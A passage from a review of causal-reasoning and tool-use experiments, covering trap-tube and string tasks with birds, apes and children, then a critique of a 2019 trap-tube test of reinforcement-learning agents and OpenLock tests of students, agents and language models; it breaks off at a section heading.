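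Chimpanzees showed the same pattern as rooks. Seed and colleagues describe a version of the task in which chimpanzees used their fingers to move food inside a box. All eight learned the base task, and one passed the equivalents of both C and D. If their tests were as long as the rooks', the probability that two or more of 15 guessing animals would pass both tests is about 2 in 100,000. The two studies therefore show that a rook or a chimpanzee can learn more than the disc rule, but that most of the animals tested did not.

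The chimpanzees then faced a new apparatus that looked different from their box, with a different size, shape, colour and material. The experienced animals solved it rapidly, while all but one of the inexperienced animals failed in 150 trials. Experience clearly helped, but it could have done so by teaching the chimpanzees to look at the floor of an apparatus before moving food across it.

Three of six New Caledonian crows, a species that makes tools in the wild, learned the two-trap tube and then solved the trap table, a flat surface on which the animal must avoid pulling food into a hole. The two tasks look very different but have the same causal structure. Van Horik and Emery (2016) point out in *Transfer of physical understanding in a non-tool-using parrot* that every crow took the tube first. The three that failed the tube also failed the table, so the successful three may have transferred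 what they learned from the tube, or they may have been better at both tasks. The crows also failed another transfer task, a tube with two holes.

Van Horik and Emery avoided the problem of order in their own experiment by starting half of their eight parrots on each of two tasks. In one task, two identical food trays stood behind gaps of different widths, and only one gap was wide enough for a tray. In the other, the gaps were identical and one tray was too large to fit through. Six birds solved their first task by trial and error, four of those six solved the second, and one of the four did so spontaneously. To pass, a bird had to make seven correct choices in a row, or nine out of ten, within a session of ten trials. A bird that guessed would pass 2.3 percent of sessions (24 of the 1,024 possible sequences of choices), but its chance of passing at least once in ten sessions would be about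 one in five. After allowing for this, they found that the birds' success on the first task was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), while their success on the second was (p = 0.009).

### When drawings replace the real parts

Experimenters have given many species a choice between two strings or strips of cloth, one whole and one broken, with food attached to each. Cotton-top tamarins coped with most changes to colour, shape and texture, whereas pigeons failed when the shape and colour changed. However, an animal could pass nearly all such tests by following one broad visual rule, which is to avoid any gap between itself and the food.

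Mayer, Call and colleagues (2014) reversed the method in *Abstract Knowledge in the Broken-String Problem* by keeping the look of the gap but removing its function. In the visible version, the animal saw a whole string and a broken one on a table. In the covered version, a lid hid the middle of both strings, and the experimenters stuck a whole string and a broken one onto the lid, directly above the real ones. The animal could still see the food and pull the ends. If it had learned only that a gap means no food, the lid should have made little difference.

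Eight of 12 chimpanzees and bonobos solved the visible version, as did six capuchins. They also passed a check in which the whole string was shorter than the near piece of the broken one, so they had not just been choosing the longer string. None of the apes or capuchins, including those that had just solved the visible version, solved the covered version in up to 120 trials.

The lid also hid the strings as they moved, so Mayer and colleagues ran a memory test with six new chimpanzees and twelve children aged three and a half. These participants saw the real strings for two or three seconds before a plain lid covered them. All three chimpanzees and all six children that had already taken the visible version passed. Among those that took the memory test first, only one chimpanzee and one child passed. Seeing the strings move helps a learner solve the problem at first, but not seeing them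 move cannot be the only reason experienced apes failed with the drawn strings.

Strings stuck to a raised lid look different from strings on a table, so a rule tied closely enough to the original scene would fail to transfer for perceptual reasons. But the apes also did not learn to use the drawn gap, even after many trials in which it perfectly predicted the outcome. A learner that simply associated visible patterns with reward should have learned to use it.

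Experiments with children show a wide gap between the two abilities. The table below includes the strings and the trap box, which Seed and Call gave to children either with the traps visible or with stickers on a cover in their place. The counts for the box come from Seed and colleagues. Seed and Call later published the experiments as *Space or physics?* (2014), which confirms that children aged two and a half to four and a half failed the covered box.

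| Age | Solved visible strings | Solved drawn strings | Solved visible trap box | Solved covered trap box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2½ | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 4 of 8 | None |
| 3½ | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 8 of 8 | None |
| 4½ | – | – | – | 0 of 8 |
| 5½ | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 | – | 3 of 8 |
| 6½ | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 | – | 8 of 16 |

Most children solved the visible tasks by three and a half, but only about half could use the stand-ins two or three years later. Of the 12 youngest children who solved the visible box, 11 also passed designs C and D, a much higher proportion than among the rooks or chimpanzees. Two children who failed the covered box scored well below chance. They had noticed the sticker that marked the trap but kept moving the reward towards it.

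Young children can learn arbitrary cues in other settings. In experiments cited by Mayer and colleagues, children aged two to four quickly learned that a blue block, and not a red one, set off a sound. The mechanism there was hidden, whereas children can see how pulling a string brings food closer. Mayer and colleagues suggest that a child or an ape who knows how strings work may dismiss a drawing on a lid as irrelevant. Older children did better with the drawn strings if they had first seen the real ones (83 percent correct, against 62 percent), which fits the idea that they were learning to read the drawing as a picture of strings.

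According to the University of Cambridge, an experiment based on Aesop's fable of the crow and the pitcher found that children aged about seven and older give more weight to physics than to what had previously earned them a reward, even when the two conflict.

### The cost of handling a tool

An animal can fail a tool task because the tool is hard to handle. The original trap tube required animals to push food away from themselves, which primates find difficult. Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *How great apes perform on a modified trap-tube task*, widened the tube so that ten apes could either push the food or rake it towards them. Nine preferred to rake. Two orangutans and one chimpanzee learned to avoid the trap, in 44 trials on average, and stopped avoiding it when the experimenters inverted the tube. All three then failed the original task, in which they had to push, and would have appeared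 to know nothing about traps if that had been their only test.

The number of tools also affects performance. In Povinelli's version of the trap table, two rakes were already in place, one behind a hole and one behind a painted patch of the same size. Most of his chimpanzees chose between them at random. Seed and colleagues report that another team got the same result with 20 chimpanzees in the first ten trials. When those 20 had a single rake and could decide where to put it, 80 percent raked from the correct side on their first trial.

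Other experimenters removed most of the tool use. In *Non tool-using rooks, Corvus frugilegus, solve the trap-tube problem*, Tebbich, Seed and colleagues gave eight rooks a tube with the stick already inserted, and three solved the task. Eight chimpanzees that could move the food with their fingers all learned to avoid the trap, after 66 trials on average. In a follow-up with 15 chimpanzees, about half used a tool and the rest used their fingers, and performance differed significantly between the two groups.

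In *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes*, Voelter and Call (2014) tested how using a stick affects apes' ability to steer food past traps in a multi-level maze. Some apes used a stick and others used their fingers. Some could see how the traps blocked the way, while others saw only coloured marks where the traps were. Apes that used their fingers did better than those that used a stick, and partly planned their moves several steps ahead. The stick users failed to learn to avoid the traps and did about as badly as apes that had only the coloured marks. But apes that had already learned to avoid the traps coped with both the stick and the marks. Voelter and Call suggest that a tool user has to track two relations at once, between tool and food and between food and surface, and that this may overload its attention.

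An ape that knows what a hole does may therefore be unable to use that knowledge while using a stick. The same experiments do not show that its knowledge is general, though. In 2008, Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares found that great apes could solve both the trap tube and the trap table, but saw no evidence that learning one helped with the other. The apes may have learned a separate visual rule for each apparatus. Seed and colleagues suggest another explanation, that an animal may know what causes what within each problem without noticing that the two problems are alike. In a later study that they cite, apes that did well on some trap tasks also tended to do well at inferring which of two cups still held food after an experimenter had dragged both across holes. General knowledge of holes could explain that correlation, but so could some apes being more attentive than others.

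### The dispute over relational reinterpretation

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli hold that only people reason abstractly about relations, a view they named the relational reinterpretation hypothesis in 2008. On this view, an animal can learn that food moves when a string reaches all the way to it, but it cannot represent connection or force as such, and so cannot see that a string, a hook and a rake all do the same job. The evidence for this view included an experiment in which Povinelli showed chimpanzees that a tool was broken, then pushed the two pieces together so that the break was hard to see. The chimpanzees did not avoid the broken tool. Seed and colleagues reply that the chimpanzees might have failed because of a lapse of attention or memory over a few trials.

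They put more weight on pairs of scenes that look nearly the same but differ in what causes what. In the experiment with the dragged cups, one hole had a transparent cover and the other was open. From the first trial, the apes chose the cup that had crossed the covered hole. In a control, both holes were covered while the cups moved, and the experimenters opened one afterwards. The apes saw the same final scene but chose at random, so in the first condition they were not just avoiding cups next to open holes.

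Another experiment used a balance beam with a closed cup at each end. When food in one cup tipped the beam, chimpanzees chose the lower cup. When the experimenter pushed one side down by hand, the beam moved the same way and stopped in the same position, but the chimpanzees showed no preference. In a third experiment, chimpanzees had to find juice in one of five closed bottles. They quickly learned to open the heavy bottle first, but did not learn to pick one with a distinctive colour, although colour predicted the juice just as well. Weight is not simply easier for apes to notice, since they learned it no faster than colour in a separate task where both were arbitrary signals.

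Birds show a similar preference for cues that physically affect the outcome. In *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types* (Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues, 2011), crows could raise food floating out of reach in a tube of water by dropping in stones. They soon learned to choose objects that raised the food, but did not learn to tell the same kinds of object apart when the link to the food was arbitrary. *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* (Jelbert and colleagues, 2014) recounts a test in which jays earned food by dropping stones into a tube of one colour but not into a tube of another. With only the reward to guide them, no jay came to prefer the rewarded colour.

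Povinelli has since concluded that no experiment of this kind can settle the matter. Povinelli and Henley (2020), in *More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to Strong Inferences*, argue this using an experiment of their own. Seven chimpanzees with years of practice using tools had to drag a wooden block with food on it across a table, using a rope around a peg. When the rope was a closed loop, pulling any part of it moved the block, and the chimpanzees always succeeded. When it was an untied length draped around the peg, they had to hold both ends, because pulling only one dragged the rope off. Only one chimpanzee got this right on the first trial, but five of the seven had mastered it by the fourth.

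Povinelli and Henley argue that an animal could learn this fast without insight into how force passes along a rope. It would only need to learn that pulling two lengths moves the block and pulling one does not. Their general argument has two main premises. The first is that any creature with abstract concepts of force or connection must also have perceptual representations of ropes and blocks, whereas a creature can have the perceptual representations alone. The second is that a test has to resemble something the animal has met before, or the animal could not make sense of it. They conclude that success can always come from perceived similarity to earlier experience or from evolved sensitivities, even when the animal scores perfectly from the first trial.

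They apply the same reasoning to the experiments on weight. They argue that apes link effort with food more readily than colour with food because apes have lifted food all their lives and their species evolved doing so. On this view, a preference for causal cues over arbitrary ones shows which associations an animal is prepared to learn. The results with birds can be read similarly, and in a 2018 meta-analysis Povinelli and colleagues attributed the birds' success in the water task to trial and error.

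Critics object that such explanations are made up after the fact for each new result. Povinelli and Henley answer that the explanation follows from their first premise and applies to every experiment of this type, including future ones. Critics also argue that one abstract concept is simpler than a long list of perceptual rules. Povinelli and Henley reply that abstract concepts are added to the perceptual machinery and so require further assumptions. Finally, critics argue that abstract reasoning has become more plausible as positive results have accumulated. Povinelli and Henley reply that results that fit both views favour neither, however many there are.

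The argument works against anyone who treats success on a trap task as proof of an abstract concept. But it puts no limit on what perceptual reasoning can do. If such reasoning can use any visible relation, however complex, the perceptual account fits every possible score and so predicts no particular one. Povinelli and Henley acknowledge part of this when they say that progress requires independent evidence about the limits of perceptual reasoning or about what abstract reasoning adds. Their standard would also apply to people. The undergraduates' success with working traps would not show that they had a concept of gravity, so one would have to ask them.

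*Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* (2025) reports that both chimpanzees and humans tell sequences of events apart more easily when the sequences are framed causally. In the task, participants could learn how objects in a tube act on one another. The result extends the contrast between causal and arbitrary information beyond tool use, but Povinelli and Henley's objection applies to it as well.

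Much of the dispute does not affect the narrower question of whether a learner has picked up the tool relationship or a surface feature. The rule "pull the food whichever way leaves a clear path to a place where I can reach it" solves all four designs of the two-trap tube. Povinelli and Henley could call this rule perceptual, since every part of the path is in view, and Seed and colleagues could call it structural, since it depends on what floors, discs and plugs do to food. Either way, the rule is about how moving the food leads to getting it. The rook that passed both C and D may have followed this rule or a different one, but it cannot have had a single fixed response to the black disc.

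## The 2019 trap-tube experiment with reinforcement-learning agents

Wenke, Saunders, Qiu and Fleming, at the company Fomoro AI, tested reinforcement-learning agents on the trap tube in 2019. Researchers at the time usually used one test set and one score to measure how well an agent generalised. Wenke and colleagues proposed several test sets, each with a different kind of change, so that the pattern of passes and failures would give clues to what an agent had learned. Their agents were small and had little training by today's standards, so the scores don't indicate what current agents can do. The experiment is more useful as an early statement of the method and for its lessons about designing such tests.

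### The grid and its rules

The world is a grid of 12 by 12 cells. The agent sees the whole grid at every step, with each cell represented by three numbers that make up a colour. It can therefore recognise objects only by their colours and how those colours are arranged.

The food sits in an enclosure with pieces of tube on two opposite sides and the trap and the exit on the other two. The agent cannot walk through any of the four sides, but the food can pass through the exit. At each step the agent chooses one of four directions to move and one of four directions to grasp, which makes 16 combinations. If the tool is in the next cell in the direction of the grasp, the tool moves with the agent. In the intended solution, the agent brings the tool to the tube and uses it to move the food out through the exit. The only reward is one point for reaching the food, and an episode lasts at most 50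 steps.

The trap in this grid is a barrier. Wenke and colleagues describe no way to lose the food, as a monkey would by pushing it into a real trap, so moving it towards the trap seems to waste only time. The agent can try one side of the enclosure and then the other.

### What each test changes

The base task is one fixed scene. Wenke and colleagues define three ways to change it, which they call perceptual, structural and symbolic:

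- The layout change ("perceptual") puts the agent, the food, the tool, the trap and the exit in new places, turns the tool and the tube, and resizes the tube.
- The colour change ("structural") gives new colours to the tool, the trap, the tube, the exit and the ground, while the agent and the food keep theirs. The colours are points on the surface of a sphere with red, green and blue as its three axes.
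- The swap ("symbolic") picks one item from the list of tool, trap, tube and exit, and exchanges its properties with those of the tool. The tool still behaves like a tool.

The changes can occur alone or together, which gives seven test sets. Wenke and colleagues released the environments as a software package. Its PyPI page, *Gym Tool Use*, lists the base task and all seven changed versions.

### How the agent learns

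The experiment trained its agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which was already a standard choice. The agent plays a batch of episodes, here 1,024, and PPO compares the reward that followed each action with the reward the network had predicted. It then makes actions that did better than predicted more likely and those that did worse less likely. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in one update, so that a few lucky episodes do not undo what the agent has learned.

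This works only if some episodes earn a reward. If a solution takes eight free moves and four moves with the tool in hand, an agent that acts at random has a chance of (1/4)⁸ × (1/16)⁴, or about one in four billion, of making exactly those moves in a row. The chance of reaching the food is far higher because many other routes also lead to it, but an untrained agent could still play for a very long time without earning a reward.

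Wenke and colleagues therefore trained some agents with a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for surprising results. One part of the network predicts what the agent will observe after its next action, and the bonus is larger when that prediction is less accurate. Another part predicts which action came between two successive observations, which trains the network to attend to things the agent can affect. When the agent first drags the tool, the prediction of what it will observe is likely to be poor and the bonus large. As that prediction improves, the bonus shrinks and the agent has more reason to try something else. The bonus does not depend on the food, so it rewards dragging an object whether or not that helps the agent get the food.

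The agent's network also has a memory, a gated recurrent unit that passes a summary of earlier steps on to the next one, and it receives the previous action and reward as inputs. The agent could therefore try one side of the enclosure, find it blocked and remember the result. It could also learn a fixed sequence of moves by tracking its progress through them.

The network may have made the task harder by pooling its results over the whole grid after a few layers that detect local patterns. Pooling preserves whether a pattern is present but discards much of the information about where it is, and the agent has to find a tool that may be several cells away. Wenke and colleagues note a related limitation, that layers that detect local patterns suit nearby objects but may not be enough for interactions between distant ones.

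### Training on one scene

In the first experiment, each agent trained only on the base scene, for up to 256,000 episodes. All five runs with the curiosity bonus solved it, after an average of 102,000 episodes (standard deviation 60,000), while none of the five runs without the bonus did. If the bonus made no difference, the chance that the five successful runs would be exactly the five with the bonus is 1 in 252, so the bonus very probably helped.

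The agents then faced the changed scenes with no further training and failed all of them except those that happened to be identical to the base scene. Wenke and colleagues report this in one sentence, without scores for the separate test sets.

The agents' failure when only the colours changed is the most informative part of this result. Every object stayed where it was, so the moves that solved the base scene would have worked again. The agents must therefore have been reacting to what they saw rather than replaying a memorised sequence. They had not necessarily learned a rule such as "go to the red cell", because unfamiliar colours may have disrupted the network, as they might after a neutral change in the toy tube.

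The other failures are hardly surprising, because an agent that has seen the tool in only one place has had no chance to learn that it can be elsewhere. Kirk and colleagues note that benchmarks with a single training scene and many test scenes usually change only what the agent sees, because the problem is so hard. They see no reason to expect an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent to respond correctly when something that never varied in training takes an entirely new value. On this view, the agents' failure mostly reflects what they trained on. An agent with the same capacity for learning about tools might have done much better after practising in ten or a hundred layouts.

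### Training on every change at once

In the second experiment, every training episode combined all three changes, with new random values each time. Training lasted 500 batches, or 512,000 episodes. Wenke and colleagues then tested the agents on all seven sets. The table gives the average percentage of scenes solved over five runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Changes in the test scenes | PPO | PPO with curiosity |
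|---|---|---|
| Layout | 0% | 2% ± 3% |
| Colours | 0% | 0% |
| Layout and colours | 0% | 0% |
| Swap | 35.5% ± 10.9% | 40.2% ± 16.9% |
| Layout and swap | 7% ± 3.6% | 29.7% ± 8.1% |
| Colours and swap | 19.4% ± 3.2% | 33.1% ± 19.7% |
| Layout, colours and swap | 4.4% ± 3.2% | 24.4% ± 9% |

Wenke and colleagues conclude that the environments are hard for existing methods, because no agent fully solved any of the sets. They think the same agents might master the environments with enough computing power, but hope for methods that need less of it.

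The paper does not discuss the most striking pattern in its table. With curiosity, the agents solved between 24 and 40 percent of the scenes in every set that included the swap, and at most 2 percent in every set without it. The swap was meant to test symbolic reasoning, which in the paper's framework requires the deepest abstraction of the three kinds of transfer. An agent that had learned to use the tool but had trouble with changed appearances should have done worse when the swap made the tool look like something else.

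The gap is even larger than the table shows, because the tool can be swapped with itself. If all four items are equally likely, this happens in a quarter of the scenes and changes nothing. In the set with all three changes, those scenes are equivalent to scenes with only layout and colour changes, where the agents scored zero. All of the successes must then have come from the other three quarters, so the agents solved about 24.4 / 0.75 = 33 percent of the scenes in which the tool was swapped with another item.

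### Why did the swap make the task easier?

Adding the swap to the colour change raised the score from 0 to 33 percent. Wenke and colleagues do not explain this, so the explanation here is inferred from the published scores and picture captions. If the swap exchanged only colours, adding it should have made almost no difference, because the colour change already gives the tool, the trap and the exit random colours. Exchanging two of those colours would only produce another random colouring, provided they are all drawn by the same method.

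The tube might be an exception. It has two pieces, and if the tool swaps colours with only one of them, the pieces no longer match, which never happens under the colour change alone. But this could happen in at most a quarter of the scenes, again assuming equal chances. To score 24.4 percent on the set with all three changes, the agents would have had to solve almost every scene with a mismatched tube and none of the others, even though both kinds of scene would require the same moves. A colour swap alone is therefore a very unlikely explanation.

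The paper's wording suggests another possibility, that the swap exchanges positions as well as colours. The paper describes an exchange of "structural and perceptual properties", and the perceptual change alters positions, sizes and orientations. If positions are swapped, the tool would become one wall of the enclosure, and the piece of wall it replaced would lie elsewhere on the grid. The agent could then drag the tool aside and walk straight to the food without using the tool on it.

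Wenke and colleagues' caption for an example of a swapped scene fits this reading. The tool in that scene looks like the bottom of the tube. The agent moves the tool "away from the direct path to the food" and then walks towards the food. In the captions for the two other kinds of change, the agent instead uses the tool to move the food out through the exit.

A policy that pulls at each side of the enclosure until one moves, and then walks in, would fail in every scene without a swap, because none of the four sides would move. It would succeed in every scene where the tool had traded places with a wall, which is up to 75 percent of the scenes in each set with the swap. The agents fell well short of 75 percent, but they succeeded in the same four sets as this policy would and failed in the same three.

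The results without the curiosity bonus support the same conclusion. Plain PPO never solved the base scene when trained on that scene alone, but it solved 35.5 percent of the scenes in the swap set. Some swapped scenes were evidently so much easier than the base scene that an agent could solve them by chance early in training and then learn from them. The bonus would help further when the wall is movable, because it rewards the agent for dragging objects.

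The swap might also have left a gap in the enclosure, for instance if the tool was shorter than the piece it replaced. The agent could then have reached the food without touching the tool. The released code could settle the matter, and these are the checks to run:

- In the function that performs the swap, see whether it exchanges the positions of objects or only their colours.
- Generate a thousand swapped starting scenes and count how often the tool is next to the food.
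- In each successful episode, see whether the food moved before the agent reached it. If it stayed where it was, the agent did not use the tool to get it out.
- Split the scores by what the tool traded with. If movable walls are the explanation, the score should be close to zero when the tool traded with itself.

If these checks confirm the explanation, the highest scores in the table are unrelated to symbols or to using a tool on a target. If they show instead that the food left through the exit, the scores would be hard to explain, because the agents would have used the tool more successfully when its colours were changed than when it had its original ones.

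### Other weaknesses of the design

The second experiment gives no evidence that the agents could do the base task. It includes no score for the base scene, and the agents failed almost every scene that resembled it. In the animal experiments, only rooks and chimpanzees that had learned the base task went on to the transfer tests. An agent that never learned to get food out of the tube has no skill to transfer, so its failure after a change of colour does not show that it relied on colour.

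The same experiment tested agents on the kinds of change they had trained on. The test scenes were mostly new, since there are endless possible colours, but even a perfect score would have shown only that agents can handle new examples of familiar changes. Kirk and colleagues think this should be the standard way to test all reinforcement-learning agents, because it matches more real-world uses than testing them on their training scenes. But they call it a weak test of generalisation, which shows little more than that an agent has not memorised those scenes.

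Wenke and colleagues also took their scores from the point in training where the overall evaluation was highest, which makes the scores somewhat too high. For example, if an agent solved 20 percent of scenes on average throughout training and was evaluated on 100 scenes at each of 50 points, the best of the 50 scores would be about 29 percent by chance alone. This bias makes the exact percentages less reliable, but it cannot explain why the swap helped so much, since chance would not produce higher scores for the same four sets in both columns of the table.

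The swap set alone is also a weak test because it contains only about four different scenes, if the layout and the other colours stay as in the base scene. The agents in the first experiment always acted the same way in the same scene. If that was also true in the second, each agent either always solved a given scene or never did, so learning one more scene would raise its score by 25 percentage points. An agent that had memorised only the base scene would already score 25 percent, because swapping the tool with itself leaves that scene unchanged.

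Success on the colour test would also have been hard to interpret. If the layout is fixed, an agent could pass by repeating learned moves without using visual input, and so seem to have structural knowledge. The paper is not quite consistent about whether the layout is fixed, since it says that the tool starts in a random position but also that the base task stays the same. The agents in the first experiment failed the test, so they were not just repeating moves, but another agent might. Combining new colours with new layouts would prevent an agent from passing this way.

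More basically, no test reverses what a familiar part does while keeping everything else the same. The two-trap designs that Seed and colleagues describe do this by keeping the black disc but changing whether a bird should pull towards it or away. An equivalent scene in the grid would have the part that looks like the exit block the food and the part that looks like the trap let it through. The swap never produces such a scene, because it always involves the tool. An agent that had learned to bring food to the cell with the exit's colour would therefore never meet a scene where this rule directly conflicted with what the exit does.

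Fewer test environments vary the rules by which the world responds to actions. Kirk and colleagues list 55 environments, including the trap tube, that researchers could use to test zero-shot generalisation. Of these, 42 vary the starting arrangement, 29 vary what the agent sees, and 19 vary the rules. Kirk and colleagues attribute the difference to engineering, since redrawing or rearranging objects is easier than building a simulator whose rules can change. They classify the trap tube as varying all three, although in a grid like this one, changing how an object looks can be the same as changing what it does.

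### A better experiment

The two experiments trained agents either on one scene or on every kind of change. More useful tests would train an agent on some kinds of change and then present another for the first time. Kirk and colleagues describe several ways to do this in environments that let the researcher control each property separately. A mild version trains an agent on new layouts in the old colours and on the old layout in new colours, then tests it on new layouts in new colours. A stricter version leaves one kind of change out of training.

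The released environments already allow the strict version for layouts and colours. Repairing the swap would not be enough for the third kind, because training on random colours would already cover a swap that exchanged only colours. It would be better to replace the swap with a reversal of roles, in which the trap and the exit keep their colours and places but exchange functions.

For an agent to pass such a test at first sight, the scene has to contain some sign of what each part does apart from its colour. The pebbles in the toy tube would serve, provided that both disappear before the agent starts to act. The three experiments would then be:

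| What varies in training | What is new in the test | Which simple policy should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Layout, with the same colours throughout | Colours | One that relies on particular colours |
| Colours, with the same layout throughout | Layout | A fixed sequence of moves, or a rule about position |
| Layout, with a green exit and a red trap throughout | Roles: green now blocks the food and red lets it through | One that brings the food to the green side |

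To test the reversal of roles, the experimenter should pair each test scene with another that is identical in every cell when the agent starts to act, and record which end the agent tries first. The two scenes would differ only in the functions of the two ends and in how the pebbles moved earlier. Any policy that ignores the pebbles makes the same choice in both scenes, so it is right in one and wrong in the other and scores exactly 50 percent, whatever colours or positions it relies on. An agent can score higher only by using the pebbles' earlier movement.

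If the agents that trained with green exits failed the reversal, the experiment would need a control, because they might have been unable to learn from pebbles at all. A second group could train with random colours in random layouts, so that the pebbles were the only reliable guide. If this group learned the task, the network could use the pebbles, and the first group's failure would show a preference for colour. If the second group also failed, the experimenter would need a better network or longer training before drawing any conclusion about tools.

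Before any of these tests, each agent should solve, say, 90 percent of new scenes that contain only the changes it was trained on. The experimenter should also use scores on such scenes to choose the final version of each agent, and should not use the test scenes until the end.

The 2019 experiment also lacked simple agents for comparison. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), which describes a virtual laboratory for tests from animal psychology, supplies agents that act at random, to establish what chance performance is, and agents that follow hand-written rules. In the trap-tube grid, four comparisons would be particularly useful:

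| Comparison | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|
| An agent that acts at random | The scenes need little skill |
| An agent that trains without seeing the grid | A fixed sequence of moves is enough |
| An agent that pulls at each wall and walks in if one moves | The enclosure has a movable wall |
| The trained agent with its grasp switched off | The scenes do not require the tool |

Running the random agent would take almost no effort, since the example code on PyPI already picks random actions. If Wenke and colleagues had reported its score on each of the seven sets, readers could have seen whether the swapped scenes were easier.

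An exhaustive search can check more thoroughly than any agent whether a scene requires the tool. A grid of 144 cells allows at most 144³, or about three million, combinations of positions for the agent, the tool and the food, which an ordinary computer can search quickly. For each test scene, the experimenter would first disable grasping and search for any route to the food within 50 steps. A second search would allow grasping but keep the food where it was, to find scenes where dragging a wall aside is enough. The test should exclude any scene that has a solution in either search. In the remaining scenes, the agent can succeed only by using the tool to move the food.

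An agent that passed all these tests might still depend on an irrelevant property of the tool. *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) illustrates how to find such properties in another grid, where an agent has to free a ball from a lava tile by pushing a brown box onto the lava. By changing the box's features and observing the effects, the agent can learn that a substitute must be rigid and movable but can be any colour, and so choose a red ball when there is no box. In the trap-tube grid, the experimenter could make similar changes to test what the agent has learned, altering the tool's colour in one test and its length or whether it can be dragged in another. An agent that has learned the tool relationship should ignore the colour but stop reaching for a stick that is too short or fixed to the ground, provided it has had a chance to see that the stick will not work.

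Five runs are too few to draw conclusions about a training method, because each agent is only one example of what training produces, even if it is tested on thousands of scenes. If each agent were equally likely to do better after either of two changes, the chance that all five would do better after the same one would be 1 in 16. With ten agents it would be 1 in 512. Separate scores for each agent would also matter more than the average, since an average of 75 percent on the reversal of roles could come from ten agents that are each right three times out of four, or from five that always use the pebbles and five that ignore them.

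## Agents in simulated worlds, compared with people and retested after changes

Most agents in the 2019 trap-tube experiment could not do the base task, and nobody else played the same grid for comparison. Other researchers have built games that give people and agents the same problems, or games that agents play competently before something changes.

### Levers and doors

Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues (2018), in *Human Causal Transfer*, asked 240 students to escape from a virtual room in a task called OpenLock. Seven levers surround a robot arm, and the door opens only after the player pushes a correct pair of levers in the right order. Each attempt allows three moves, two for levers and one for the door, and then the room resets. The player has 30 attempts to find every combination that works. Players have to discover for themselves that only the grey levers matter and the white ones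 never move.

The levers follow one of two causal structures. In a common-cause room, one lever releases the other working levers, and any of those unlocks the door. In a common-effect room, any of several levers releases one final lever, which unlocks the door. Rooms with three working levers have two solutions, and rooms with four working levers have three solutions.

One hundred and sixty of the students first played six three-lever rooms with one structure, then a four-lever room with either the same structure or the other one. Both groups had equal practice with the arm and the colours, so a difference between them should come from the structure. Students who had trained on the matching structure needed fewer attempts in common-cause rooms (p = 0.01) and in common-effect rooms (p < 0.001). They had learned something specific to the structure and could use it with a new arrangement and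 an extra lever.

The learning agent, a double deep Q-network (a refinement of DQN), played under different conditions. It received 16 yes-or-no facts about the room instead of a picture, had 300 attempts per room, and went through the training rooms 100 times. It also kept learning in the four-lever rooms, so the test was not zero-shot. In common-effect rooms, 42 percent of its attempts opened the door after training in common-effect rooms, compared with 16 percent after training in common-cause rooms. In common-cause rooms, about 30 percent of its attempts succeeded after either kind of training.

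Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the agent formed no useful abstraction. The gap in common-effect rooms might reflect some transfer, but it is weak evidence without a measure of how much runs vary. When the agent trained only on four-lever rooms, it opened the door less often as training went on, which is a clearer sign of trouble.

The agent also had no memory. Every attempt in a room starts from the same input, so even an agent that knew the levers well would repeat one solution unless random exploration led it to another. Edmonds and colleagues added the number of solutions already found to the input, but this made no difference. They suggest testing agents with a proper memory, because either a lack of memory or a lack of causal knowledge could produce these scores.

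A follow-up, *Theory-based Causal Transfer* (Edmonds, Ma and colleagues, 2019), gives better evidence because some of its agents learned the task. Six algorithms had 700 attempts per room and 200 passes through the rooms. PPO and a related algorithm, when trained only on four-lever rooms, eventually needed about 10 attempts to find all the solutions in common-cause rooms and about 25 in common-effect rooms. Practice on three-lever rooms, which should have helped, left agents worse off than those that began with four levers, except for one algorithm in common-cause rooms.

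The same researchers built an agent that began with a short list of possible structures and the assumption that all the rooms shared the same one. With 30 attempts per room and a single pass, it performed much like the students. This shows that such assumptions are enough for transfer in OpenLock, but because the designers supplied them, it doesn't show how an agent could learn them.

### Language models in the locked room

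In *Grounding Before Generalizing*, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on OpenLock. Newer versions have since replaced all four. Each model first played a four-lever room unaided. In a second experiment, the prompt also listed the three solutions to another room with the same structure. The table compares the results with those of the students from 2018.

| Player | Average attempts without help | Average attempts with earlier experience or solutions | Statistically significant? |
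|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20.7 | 13.9 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | Yes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15.7 | 12.9 | No |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | No |

Earlier experience cut the average number of attempts students needed to find a first solution from 9.0 to 5.0, but it did not significantly speed up any model's first solution. Xiang and colleagues infer that people carry over an abstract structure that guides them from the start, while models have to work out the new room before they can use earlier knowledge.

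The students' faster start may have a simpler explanation. The trained students had played six rooms and could have learned that white levers never move and that pulling is unnecessary. A player who knows only this has four grey levers to choose from, which gives 12 ordered pairs, three of which open the door. Trying the pairs in random order finds the first solution after an average of

(12 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 3.25 attempts

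The students could therefore have averaged 5.0 without knowing the structure. The models had no such practice, only a list of which levers to push in another room. Gemini also had less scope to improve, since it needed only 4.75 attempts for its first solution without help.

Knowing the structure helps most after the first solution, because the player doesn't know which lever plays which part until then. The player can then keep the first lever and change the second in a common-cause room, or keep the second and change the first in a common-effect room. With the old solutions in its prompt, Gemini needed 1.13 further attempts on average to find its second solution, down from 3.30. The minimum is 1, so Gemini used the structure almost perfectly. The experimenters could confirm this by giving it solutions from a room with the other structure, as the 2018 experiment did with students. Those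 solutions should slow Gemini down if it is using the structure.

Xiang and colleagues report that one structure was easier than the other for models but not for people. They also take the models' difference as a sign of shallow learning. But the students in the 2018 study did find common-effect rooms harder, both in the transfer test and by the end of practice on four-lever rooms.

The input format made a large difference to some models' performance. When GPT-5.2 read a description, it found every solution in all common-cause rooms and in 67 percent of common-effect rooms. With only images, it did so in 39 percent and 10 percent, respectively. Gemini solved every room in both formats. The students worked from a visual display, so comparing them with models that read text leaves out part of the students' task.

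### Animal tests in a virtual arena

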